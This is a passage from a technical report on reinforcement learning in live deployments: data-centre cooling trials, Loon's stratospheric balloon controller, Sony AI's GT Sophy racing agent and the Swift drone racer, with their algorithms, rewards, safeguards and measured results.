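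The length of a trial also affects its results. BCOOLER's engineers had months to find conflicting limits and broken sensors. A three-day test of its first version would probably have produced worse results.

### Did Google's data centres use RL?

Google's data centres are the best-known example of AI cooling, but descriptions of them are confusing because Google used several systems. The first used supervised prediction. The next, an autonomous system, used roughly the same kind of RL as BCOOLER. A separate system for server floors used predictive control with a learned model.

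DeepMind announced the first system in 2016. Its neural networks learned from past sensor records to predict a data centre's energy overhead, temperature and pressure, and staff applied the settings the program recommended. DeepMind called this machine learning and did not mention RL in the announcement. The well-known 40% reduction in cooling energy also comes from this announcement and was based on a test at one live data centre.

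In 2017 the program began to control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that every five minutes, networks predicted the energy use that would follow each possible action. The program discarded actions with low confidence and chose the best of the rest. The local control system checked each instruction again, and the older rules remained as a fallback. Gamble and Gao don't use the term RL either. The evidence that the program used RL comes from Luo and colleagues, who call BCOOLER's method RL and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

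The server-floor system regulated fans and water valves near the machines. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. For three hours, the program varied the fans and valves at random within a safe range, and from the results it learned a linear model of how they affected temperature and air pressure. After that, it used the model every 30 seconds to plan the next several steps and carried out only the first. This is model predictive control, but Lazic and colleagues also call it model-based RL because the program learned the model from its own experiments. Both names are defensible, and Mulayim and colleagues describe the boundary between the two methods as "blurry".

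Lazic and colleagues also tested whether old records could replace the three hours of experiments. They trained a second model on a week of data from the existing controllers. Under similar conditions, control with this model cost about 7% more, because the existing controllers had hardly varied their settings. BCOOLER's engineers later found the same problem in their chiller records.

The reported savings, like the labels, need careful reading. Gamble and Gao's figure of about 30% compares the autonomous system with the same sites' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, load or equipment could have contributed. Lazic and colleagues estimated a saving of about 9% in server-floor cooling costs from tests lasting about a day, and said a precise figure would need longer tests. BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% are smaller than the 40% reported in 2016, but they are much more trustworthy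 because the tests alternated between BCOOLER and the existing controls from day to day. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. It notes that the 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

### Trials reported in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result comes from a large commercial data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy from operating records to set the fans and valves of the air-cooling units in server rooms. They avoided simulators because heat flow in a server room is hard to model accurately. In 2,000 hours of live tests, the policy cut cooling energy use by 14–21% without breaking any safety limit.

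The operating records covered a narrow range of settings, so Zhan and colleagues built some physics into the learner to compensate. Their model predicts how the room changes both forwards and backwards in time, and training penalises it when the two predictions disagree. The policy's training also discourages actions that lead to such disagreement or stray far from the records. Their results are better evidence for offline RL than BCOOLER's, because BCOOLER relied on its own live data. Violations were unacceptable at the production site, so the researchers made their full comparison with other methods on a test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

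Mulayim and colleagues compared RL with model predictive control in an occupied house in Indiana, where each ran the heat pump for a month. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, and after adjusting for weather, RL saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which was better. RL also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

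RL's advantage over predictive control was that it took less labour to set up. The researchers estimate that a new house would need about two days of control work for RL and five for predictive control, plus four days of installation for either. However, the RL method they first chose was unworkable in the house, and they had to modify it substantially.

A simulator built from past records can misrepresent the effect of an action, as happened in a hotel project. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, first trained a policy in a simulator that looked up similar moments in the hotel's past data. The existing controller opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so open valves coincided with hot rooms in the records. For some units, the simulator therefore behaved as if opening a valve did not cool the room. Corrections for individual units helped, but the team eventually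 abandoned the simulator, and the second version of the system learns each night from recorded data.

That version runs on 104 units in *shadow mode*, in which the program calculates and logs valve positions while the old controller still operates the valves. Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of data and concluded that the policy was fit to take control. They say only a trial in which the policy moves the valves can establish whether it saves energy.

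## Flight trials: keeping balloons on station in the stratosphere

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided mobile internet access from balloons floating about 20 km up. In 2019 it used a policy trained in a simulator to steer real balloons. The policy kept them near their targets better than the controller that Loon's engineers had refined by hand for years. Its advantage therefore carried over from the simulator to real flights, unlike the ETA policy's. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described the work in *Nature* in 2020.

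### Steering by altitude

The balloons in these tests could control only their altitude. Winds at different altitudes blow in different directions, so a balloon that needs to go east has to find an altitude where the wind will carry it east. It pumps in air as ballast to sink and lets air out to rise. Letting air out takes almost no energy, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator that Google released later. Pumping air in takes a lot of energy, which solar panels supply by day and batteries supply at night.

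Engineers call the task *station-keeping*. The balloon has to stay within 50 km of a fixed point on the ground, and its score is the share of time it does so.

A balloon measures the wind only where it is, so its controller depends on forecasts for other altitudes. These forecasts are poor in the stratosphere because few instruments fly there. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), the company's technical record, compares Loon's main forecasts with measurements from its own balloons. The forecast wind was off by about 4.5 metres per second on average, even for the present moment. A constant error of that size would carry a balloon 50 km off course in about three hours. Forecasts occasionally even give the opposite wind direction, according to work on the US Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB* simulator.

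Checking another altitude is slow, since a Loon balloon took two to four hours to cross its full range of altitudes. Planning is also hard because there are so many possible sequences of moves. In the open simulator, a controller chooses every three minutes whether to go up, go down or stay. Over two days, that is 960 choices and $3^{960}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{458}$.

Sometimes changing altitude doesn't help, because all the winds a balloon can reach blow the same way. *High-altitude balloons*, an article in the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that steering by altitude works only to some extent, depending on the season and region. A low score can therefore result from the winds.

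### StationSeeker, the incumbent

Before RL, Loon steered almost all its automated flights with versions of one hand-designed rule. The station-keeping version, StationSeeker, first combined the wind forecast with recent measurements from the balloons, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. Estimates close to a measurement in space and time rely mostly on that measurement, and those further away rely more on the forecast. The method also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. Combining the two sources cut the error in the immediate forecast by more than 75%.

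StationSeeker then gave every reachable altitude $x$ a score, which the engineers called its promise. Without some smaller terms, such as a penalty for large moves, the score works roughly like this:

$$V(x) = (1 - C(x))\,k + C(x)\,G(x)$$

$G(x)$ is the estimated usefulness of the wind at that altitude, from about 0 to 1, and $C(x)$ is the confidence in the estimate. A useful wind is one that blows towards the station when the balloon is far away, or a slow one when the balloon is close. The constant $k$ is the value of visiting an altitude whose wind is completely unknown.

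Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and the wind at the balloon's current altitude has a usefulness of $G = 0.4$, known with full confidence ($C = 1$). That altitude scores 0.4. Another altitude has a lower estimated usefulness of 0.3, but the confidence is only 0.2, so it scores $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. The balloon therefore moves there to measure the wind. If its current wind had a usefulness of 0.6, it would stay.

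This is a strong incumbent because it accounts for forecast errors and explores when its information is poor. Its weakness is that it always moves to the altitude with the best current score, without predicting where the balloon will be in six hours or whether the battery will last until dawn.

### What the policy saw and what it earned

The RL policy received the same kind of wind estimate, taken from the Gaussian process at a fixed set of pressure levels. Greaves and Castro (2022) explain in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that the observation includes a measure of wind uncertainty, so a policy can learn when exploring is worthwhile. The observation also includes the balloon's state, such as its battery charge. The policy had three actions: up, down and stay.

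Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, describe the reward. Each step inside the circle counts in full, and outside it the reward falls off exponentially with distance. If $d$ is the distance from the station in kilometres, it has the form

$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le 50 \\ c\, e^{-(d-50)/h} & d > 50 \end{cases}$$

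where the constants $c$ and $h$ set how much a balloon earns outside the circle. A further term discourages unsafe use of power. If the reward were zero everywhere outside the circle, a policy whose balloon had drifted 300 km away would get no immediate sign that it was heading back in the right direction.

The 50 km circle was a proxy for Loon's goal of connecting people. Loon's phone signal had a radius of about 30 km, so a balloon at the edge of the circle didn't necessarily reach a user at the centre. The shape of the target also affects what a policy learns. Greaves and Castro show the RL policy staying in range longer by hugging the edge of the circle, and they present this as good planning. *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, treats similar behaviour as a fault. Some policies in the thesis learned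 to fly around the target because this earned more reward than flying through it, and they did worse in winds they had not met in training. The thesis suggests a reward that favours the centre. Both views are reasonable, since a balloon at the edge scores as well as one at the centre, but an unexpected gust can push it out.

### Learning a range of outcomes

Loon's engineers used QR-DQN, a form of *distributional* value learning. It estimates the whole range of possible returns, which can be wide when the winds are uncertain, whereas an ordinary value function estimates only the average. Suppose one altitude has a steady wind and a certain return of 60, while another is equally likely to lead to a return of 20 or 100. Both average 60, so an ordinary value function gives them the same value.

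QR-DQN represents the range by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the number that the return stays below 90% of the time. For each action, the neural network outputs estimates $\theta_\tau$ for many levels $\tau$ between 0 and 1. After each step, the program forms the usual target $y$, the reward plus a discounted estimate from the next state. It then adjusts the network to reduce the quantile loss:

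$$\rho_\tau(y - \theta_\tau) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - \theta_\tau) & y \ge \theta_\tau \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta_\tau - y) & y < \theta_\tau \end{cases}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low by 10 gives a loss of 9, while one that is too high by 10 gives a loss of only 1. Training therefore pushes low estimates up more strongly than it pushes high ones down. If $F$ is the share of targets below the estimate, raising the estimate slightly adds to the average loss at a rate of $(1-\tau)F$ and reduces it at a rate of $\tau(1-F)$. These rates are equal when $F = \tau$, so the estimate for $\tau = 0.9$ settles where 90% of the targets lie below it.

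Standard QR-DQN chooses the action whose quantiles have the highest average, so it would score the two altitudes in the example equally and not favor the safe one. Predicting many quantiles helps during training, when the network usually learns more from the same experience than it would by predicting a single average.

### Simulating forecasts that are wrong

A balloon simulator needs two sets of winds, one to show the controller as a forecast and one to move the balloon. If both came from the same data, every forecast would be perfect. A policy could then learn to pick the best altitude from the forecast without ever checking it, and that strategy would fail in flight.

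Alexander and colleagues explain how Loon kept the forecasts separate from the winds that moved the simulated balloon. Loon took the forecasts from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is an estimate of past weather based on the available observations. It then added random noise to them to produce the winds. ERA5 is smooth, as a real forecast is, because it draws on few stratospheric measurements. Real winds vary more from place to place, and the noise restored this variation.

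Because the noise differed in every run, a policy that relied entirely on the forecast would often end up in the wrong wind and earn less reward than one that changed altitude again when the wind didn't match the forecast. Domain randomisation, which drone-racing researchers apply to the physics of flight, works on the same principle, but Loon applied it to forecasts, the part of the problem its engineers trusted least. They also had measurements from their own balloons showing how large the forecast errors were.

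The rest of the simulator was unusually close to the real system. It ran most of the fleet-management software that controlled the actual balloons, connected to a simplified model of the hardware. Differences between training code and operating code, which often cause problems, were therefore small.

Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training took tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Loon's real balloons flew just under two million hours in the company's entire history. The first policy Loon flew took a few weeks to train. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) report in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that its successor trained for more than a month in Loon's production simulator.

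### The flights over Peru and the Pacific

The first flight test was over Peru in July 2019. An RL policy called cannelloni7 steered one balloon while StationSeeker steered another nearby. Both tried to stay close to a device on the ground that measured phone service, and nobody intervened. The RL balloon stayed closer throughout. But each controller steered only one balloon, and one of the two may have met better winds, so the test showed mainly that the policy could steer a real balloon.

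In the second, much larger test, a later policy called perciatelli44 steered a group of balloons above a point in the equatorial Pacific for 39 days. The balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total, equivalent to about three in the air at all times. Loon chose a place where the incumbent, StationSeeker, was known to perform very well.

Candido reports that the RL policy kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more often and used less power, but doesn't give the size of either gain. Lower power use matters because the same batteries run the phone equipment. StationSeeker tended to send balloons straight for the target, overshoot and come back. Perciatelli44 approached less often and more slowly, steered balloons to drift gently inside the circle, and saved power for when the wind carried one out. Greaves and Castro mention that RL policies on this task also tend to lower the balloon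 in the afternoon, when the panels supply the power for pumping. The balloon can then rise at night using almost no power.

These results are good evidence that the policy had a real advantage, since both controllers had the same task in the same part of the sky. But they come from one location over less than six weeks, and how well a balloon can steer by changing altitude depends on place and season. This is also a company's account of its own success, since Candido was Loon's chief technology officer. He worked on both controllers, though, and had spent years tuning the one that performed worse.

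RL performed better in the flight trials, as the simulations had predicted. The simulator could not predict where a particular balloon would go, but it only had to include a realistic variety of winds and forecast errors, so that a policy that coped with all of them would also cope with the real ones.

### Safeguards and regular service

After the Pacific test, Loon moved the RL controller into normal operations. Candido describes the change as quick and smooth, with improvements on almost every measure. Loon continued with RL mainly to save labour. The company expected to fly more types of balloon on more types of mission, and engineers would have had to design a controller by hand for each. With RL, they could change the simulator and train again.

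The policy had a narrow job in a large system. Separate software planned routes across oceans weeks ahead and decided which balloon should serve which area at what time. The station-keeping policy took over once a balloon was near its target. Several safeguards surrounded it:

- A safety layer checked the policy's commands. In the open simulator, the equivalent layer blocks pumping when the battery falls below 2.5% and allows it again above 5%.
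- Loon treated storms and closed airspace as no-fly zones. If simulations showed a significant risk that a balloon would enter one, another controller took over and steered it away.
- The policy ran in data centres on the ground and sent its commands by satellite. If a balloon lost contact, its own computers held the last altitude, prevented excess pressure and, after a set time such as three hours, started a descent.
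- Flight engineers watched the fleet day and night. They dealt mostly with exceptions, but they could override the software or drop ballast to make a balloon climb faster.

Candido calls this the first deployment of RL in a production aerospace system. It meets this report's definition of a live deployment, but Loon closed in 2021, after starting its first commercial service, in Kenya, in 2020. Alexander and colleagues say the road to commercial viability "proved much longer and riskier than hoped". They do not suggest that navigation was to blame.

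Loon has had few documented successors. The US Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB* says that the balloon maker Aerostar has also steered balloons with deep RL, but gives no measurements. Other researchers have tried to apply the method to cheaper balloons. *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with balloons that release gas to sink and drop ballast to rise, and have limited supplies of both. Its policy kept the balloon within 50 km of its target for 25% of the flight.

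### The Balloon Learning Environment

Google released the Balloon Learning Environment in February 2022, together with perciatelli44 and StationSeeker. To avoid distributing huge weather archives, its developers trained a neural network on past winds to generate new ones with similar characteristics. The simulator then adds noise, as Loon's own simulator did. Each trial covers two simulated days.

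One early use was to avoid month-long training. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method in which a new policy starts by learning from an old one and gradually stops depending on it. On the balloon task and on Atari games, this worked better than training from scratch. For a company that often changes its equipment, the time saved could determine whether retraining is practical.

The release also let outsiders test the claim that balloons needed RL. Loon had compared its policy with StationSeeker and with planners that searched through possible sequences of moves. The planners did poorly because the number of sequences grew so fast that one planner could look only eight to ten hours ahead. They also treated the forecast as certain and chose routes that a small change in the wind could ruin.

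### A planner that beats the 2020 policy

Pasetsky and colleagues returned to planning in November 2025 with a different technique. They rewrote the balloon simulator so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the outcome. Their planner generates 100 random plans for the next 12 hours, adds the previous plan and a plan to stay near the present altitude, and picks the most promising as a starting point. It then improves all 240 actions in that plan together, in up to 100 small steps. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the improved plan, then plans again. This method, a form of model predictive control, needs no training.

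The planner and perciatelli44 each flew 10,000 simulated two-day trials at random times and places in the tropics, with the same starting conditions and winds for both. The table gives the averages per trial.

| | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| RL reward | 513 | 426 |
| Power-safety violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.13 s | 0.001 s |

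The planner spent 24% more time in range than the RL policy, or an extra 1.8 hours a day, and chance can't explain a difference that large over 10,000 trials. Its extra computing time hardly matters when the balloon needs a new plan only every 72 minutes. The violations also count against the RL policy, which ran its battery down to the safety layer's limit much more often. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned against policies that rely on their safeguards in this way.

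Both controllers used the same wind estimates, so better information does not explain the result. The planner scored higher even on the reward that perciatelli44 was trained to maximise, so the choice of reward does not explain it either. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the policy's network may be unable to represent good long-range strategies, or that its training may have stopped short of the best one. They propose training the same network to imitate the planner. If the network can do so, it was adequate and the problem was in the training.

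A third possible explanation is that Perciatelli44 was trained in Loon's production simulator, which differed slightly from the open one, while the planner used the open simulator's own equations for the balloon. This probably helped the planner, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the planner still outperformed Perciatelli44 when Pasetsky and colleagues gave it much cruder equations that ignored changes in temperature, volume and battery charge. The planner did worse than Perciatelli44 only when it looked just 90 minutes ahead or went more than nine hours without a new plan.

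The RL policy did hold up better when forecasts were very bad. As Pasetsky and colleagues increased the noise, the planner's lead shrank, then disappeared at about three times the normal level. The planner treats its wind estimate as correct, a fault Loon's engineers also found in their earlier planners. Perciatelli44 had trained with inaccurate forecasts. Its inputs also cap very strong winds, which may limit the effect of extreme values on the network.

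The better controller for a real balloon therefore depends partly on how closely the simulator's normal noise matches actual forecast errors. Perciatelli44 has flown for thousands of hours in real winds, but Pasetsky and colleagues tested their planner only in simulation.

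## Contests against human champions: racing

Two RL systems have beaten champion human racers, a different baseline from the hand-designed controller that Loon used. People often confuse the two. GT Sophy, from Sony AI, drives cars only in Gran Turismo, the video game it trained in, and is now part of a commercial product. Swift, from the University of Zurich, trained in a simulator and then flew a real drone with an onboard camera and computer, but it raced on only one indoor track.

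### How GT Sophy drives

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained on Gran Turismo Sport, which runs only on PlayStation 4 consoles and only in real time. The team gathered experience faster by connecting 10 to 20 consoles, each with up to 20 cars on the track. Ten times a second, the policy receives the car's speed, the load and slip of each tyre, the shape of the track over about the next six seconds of driving, and the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars. It outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for the accelerator or brake.

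Loon's policy had only three actions, so its network could estimate a value for each and pick the best. Steering has a continuous range, so GT Sophy can't evaluate every possible action and uses an *actor-critic* method instead. The critic network estimates the return that will follow a given action. The actor network is the policy, and training adjusts it towards actions that the critic rates highly.

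Sony AI's algorithm, QR-SAC, combines this with the quantile estimates that Loon used. The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the return, and the target for quantile $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^N \left[ Z_i(s_{t+N}, a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s_{t+N}) \right]$$

The first part adds up the rewards that the car collected over the next $N = 7$ steps, or 0.7 seconds of driving. $Z_i$ is the critic's estimate of the rewards after that, where $a'$ is the action the policy would choose next. The last term encourages exploration by adding a small bonus for actions to which the policy $\pi$ gives a low probability. Training uses two critics and takes the estimates from the one with the lower average, because the actor is trained to maximise the critic's ratings and would otherwise favour overrated actions. Without the quantiles, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best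 human lap on Lago Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

Within a day or two of training, GT Sophy was faster than 95% of a reference group of human players. It trained for at least nine more days to gain the last tenths of a second, and by then it had driven more than 45,000 hours. On Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues repeated the training with 15 random seeds. All 15 runs became faster than any human. Most took about ten days, but the slowest took 25.

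### Rewards for speed and conduct

The main reward is the distance the car gains along the track from one decision to the next. Alone, it produced fast laps but did not teach the policy to win. If the car in front was quick enough, the policy followed it and earned reward for progress without risking a crash. The engineers added seven more terms to the reward and set the weights by hand for each track.

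| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Progress | Rewards metres gained along the centre line, except while off the track |
| Off course | Penalises time off the track, more at high speed |
| Wall | Penalises contact with a wall, more at high speed |
| Tyre slip | Penalises sliding tyres |
| Passing | Rewards gaining ground on a nearby car and penalises losing it |
| Any collision | Penalises contact with another car, whoever caused it |
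| Rear-end | Penalises hitting a car from behind, more at a high closing speed |
| Unsporting collision | Adds a penalty for contact that stewards would probably condemn |

The passing term, before weighting, is

$$r_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to opponent $i$ before the step and $d_i'$ is the distance after it, counted as negative once the opponent is behind. It covers opponents from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind. Cutting a gap from 10 metres to 9 earns 1, and letting it grow back to 10 costs 1. The policy therefore can't collect extra reward by dropping back and passing the same car again.

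Good conduct was harder to quantify. The game detects collisions but doesn't assign blame. In competitions, human stewards do that from the context, under ambiguous rules. The engineers tried to write formulas for blame, but as the formulas became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. This is probably because a detailed formula leaves room for contact that isn't technically the policy's fault. The engineers settled on penalising every collision. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, a higher penalty made the policy timid, so they added the narrower penalty for unsporting collisions instead.

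A week before the first contest, in July 2021, GT Sophy was still ramming opponents and blocking them aggressively, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that stewards would disqualify it. The team changed the rewards and trained new policies within that week.

### Practice opponents and rare situations

TD-Gammon became strong by playing against itself, but GT Sophy could not rely on self-play alone. When a human driver brakes slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would, a policy that has raced only against copies of itself hits the car in front and gets a penalty. The engineers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mix of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. In later experiments, a policy trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained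 against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

Some skills also come up too rarely in ordinary races for the policy to learn them. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may occur only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the opponent always drives on the right, the policy learns to pass only on the left. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped the team pick out such situations, and the team started training runs in them, with random variations. Simple controllers kept the opponents on chosen paths, including the left side of the road. When a test car lost control, the program saved the moment just before and used it as another starting point.

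The learner could still forget a skill if a random batch of training data contained few examples of it. The engineers stored the experience from each scenario separately and drew a fixed share of every batch from each one, which made the skills more stable.

### The defeat and the rematch

The first event began with time trials. Three top drivers tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times and could watch a replay of its car as they drove.

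| Track | Driver | Driver's best (s) | GT Sophy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

Gallo later improved his lap time to 114.181 seconds, faster than GT Sophy's lap in the contest. A human champion could therefore learn from the policy and close a small gap.

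GT Sophy was less successful when racing among other cars. Four copies of it raced against a team of four leading Japanese drivers on the same tracks, with points for every finishing position and double points at Sarthe. GT Sophy won two of the three races, but the humans won on points, 86–70. Sony AI attributes the defeat to GT Sophy's weak tactics among several cars at high speed, which the race at Sarthe exposed.

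In the 111 days before the rematch, Wurman and colleagues enlarged the networks, improved the training scenarios and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. They also changed how they chose a policy. Training produced thousands of saved versions, and a later one might be slightly better at passing but slightly worse in a tight corner. Automatic tests narrowed the field, a committee studied scores and videos, the remaining versions raced each other, and human test drivers gave their opinions. For Sarthe, the team used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

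GT Sophy won the October 2021 rematch 104–52 and took first and second place in every race. At Sarthe, one of its cars collided with a human driver in the first corners, fell to last place and still won. Three races are a small sample, but an informal repeat at Sarthe immediately afterwards gave a similar result. GT Sophy still received two penalties there for excessive contact, compared with one for the humans.

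GT Sophy had exact information about the cars behind it, while the humans had to use mirrors or change their view. It also reacted in under 30 milliseconds, compared with perhaps 200 to 250 for a professional athlete. But quick reactions don't explain its speed. Wurman and colleagues retrained it for time trials on Maggiore with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still beat the best human laps.

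GT Sophy's strategy was weaker than its driving. When an opponent is about to slow down for a penalty, a good human driver waits and passes easily, but GT Sophy tries to pass at once. The discount factor of 0.9896 may contribute to this. At ten decisions a second, it gives a horizon of about ten seconds, and a reward 30 seconds away counts for only 4% of its value. The listed inputs also don't include opponents' penalties, so the policy may have had no information about upcoming ones.

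### GT Sophy as a product

Most players don't want an opponent they can never beat. Sony AI and Polyphony Digital first released Gran Turismo Sophy to the public in February and March 2023, with four combinations of car and track in Gran Turismo 7. Human players had the better car except in one-on-one races, and the network had to run in real time on a PlayStation 5, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023). Peter Wurman told GTPlanet that it was hard to find cars that made the races fun for players of different abilities (*What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy*, 2023).

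The permanent version, GT Sophy 2.0, came out in November 2023 and covered more than 340 cars on nine tracks. The original policy had learned one car on one track and drove other cars badly. In GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023), Sony AI's Kaushik Subramanian says training on a single car took about ten days, so training on hundreds separately was impractical. The team gave the policy information about each car, such as its weight and which wheels the engine drives, and could then train it on hundreds of cars in about the same time.

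Version 2.0 is deliberately not superhuman. It sometimes brakes or turns badly and leaves the track, which makes it feel more like a person. The team also experimented with ignoring the agent's commands at random moments, so that it had to recover. Experts at Polyphony Digital drove against each version and reported behaviour they disliked. Sony AI then adjusted the reward terms that had probably caused it.

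GT Sophy 2.1 followed in March 2025. According to Sony AI (2025), players could choose its cars, modify them and race on any of 19 tracks. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1* describes how training automatically collected more data where the policy performed poorly. Testers used cars with swapped engines as extreme cases, but Subramanian admitted that players could still build cars that GT Sophy could not drive.

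Version 3.0 of GT Sophy has been on sale since December 2025 as part of a $29.99 PlayStation 5 expansion (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*). By mid-2026, GT Sophy could drive well over 500 cars. TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026) reports that the game update planned for 10 December 2026 includes changes to version 3.0.

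This deployment is live and has lasted three years. Its purpose is now to make races enjoyable, which is much harder to measure than lap times. Sony AI reports strong support from players, but that is weaker evidence than the 2021 race results.

### Swift, from camera to motors

Swift raced in June 2022, in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The track had seven square gates and a lap length of 75 metres. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe a system with five steps:

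1. A camera unit combines images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. It estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second. Errors in position build up over time, especially when speed blurs the images.
2. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images. Swift has a map of the track, so it can calculate its own position from the corners.
3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, uses these sightings to estimate how far the first position estimate has drifted, and corrects it.
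4. The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its own last command. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, which are the same commands that human pilots give.
5. An ordinary flight controller converts these commands into motor signals.

RL produced only the policy in step 4, a small network with two layers of 128 units. The reward was

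$$r = r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{view}} + r_{\text{smooth}} - r_{\text{crash}}$$

The progress term rewards getting closer to the next gate. The view term rewards pointing the camera at that gate, because the drone's position estimate gradually drifts when no gates are in view. The smoothness term discourages violent or sudden commands. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the episode.

The researchers trained the policy with PPO in a simulator that ran much faster than real time, which Gran Turismo's consoles could not do. The 100 million training steps therefore took only 50 minutes on one workstation.

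### Models of the simulator's errors

A policy trained in this simulator performed poorly on the real drone. The simulator omitted the errors in Swift's position estimates and some of the aerodynamic forces on the drone. Kaufmann and colleagues measured both and added them to the simulator.

The researchers flew the first policy around the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system of external cameras recorded the drone's true position and supplied it to the policy. The researchers also recorded the position estimates from Swift's own sensors, but didn't give them to the policy. The perception error at each moment was the difference between the estimated and true positions.

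This error varied randomly from run to run, so the researchers modelled it with Gaussian processes, the method StationSeeker used for winds. The model can generate many other error patterns consistent with the recorded ones, each changing smoothly through a flight as real drift does. The researchers added these errors to the positions the policy received in the next round of training.

The missing forces were much more repeatable, so a simpler model was enough. Let $s$ be the drone's state and $c$ the commanded thrust. The simulator looks up the five most similar recorded moments and averages the differences between the real and the simulated acceleration:

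$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{sim}}\right)$$

Suppose that at those five moments the real drone's forward acceleration was 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second squared lower than the simulator predicted. The simulator then subtracts 1.0 from its prediction. The researchers trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both corrections. A second round of measuring and training changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

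The usual alternative, domain randomisation, trains a policy to cope with many conditions that never occur on the real machine. Fitted error models concentrate training on the errors observed there, much as Loon's noise imitated the errors in wind forecasts, but they apply only to one drone, one track and one set of sensors.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the approaches in simulation. With simple physics and perfect observations, every method completed the track, and a planner that followed a precomputed path was fastest. With realistic physics or noisy observations, neither the planner nor a policy trained with domain randomisation finished a lap, while Swift's policy slowed only slightly. In a fairer test, the alternatives also received the model of perception error and improved, but only Swift's policy completed the track reliably. Swift still had an advantage because it had trained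 with the same model that generated the noise in these tests, so the races on the real track are stronger evidence.

The method also needed real data beyond the 50 seconds. The basic simulator already contained air-resistance formulas that the researchers had fitted to earlier flights on the same track, and models of the battery and flight controller based on logs.

### Races against three pilots

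The human pilots had a week to practise and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Two drones took off together, and the first to complete three laps won.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

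Swift won 15 of the 25 races. That alone is weak evidence that Swift was better, since an evenly matched competitor would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time. The times are stronger evidence. In a race lasting about 17 seconds, Swift's best time was half a second faster than the best human time, set by Vanover. Over several hundred laps, Swift was also faster on average and more consistent. But the human pilots sometimes chose to fly slowly, so the average exaggerates the difference in ability.

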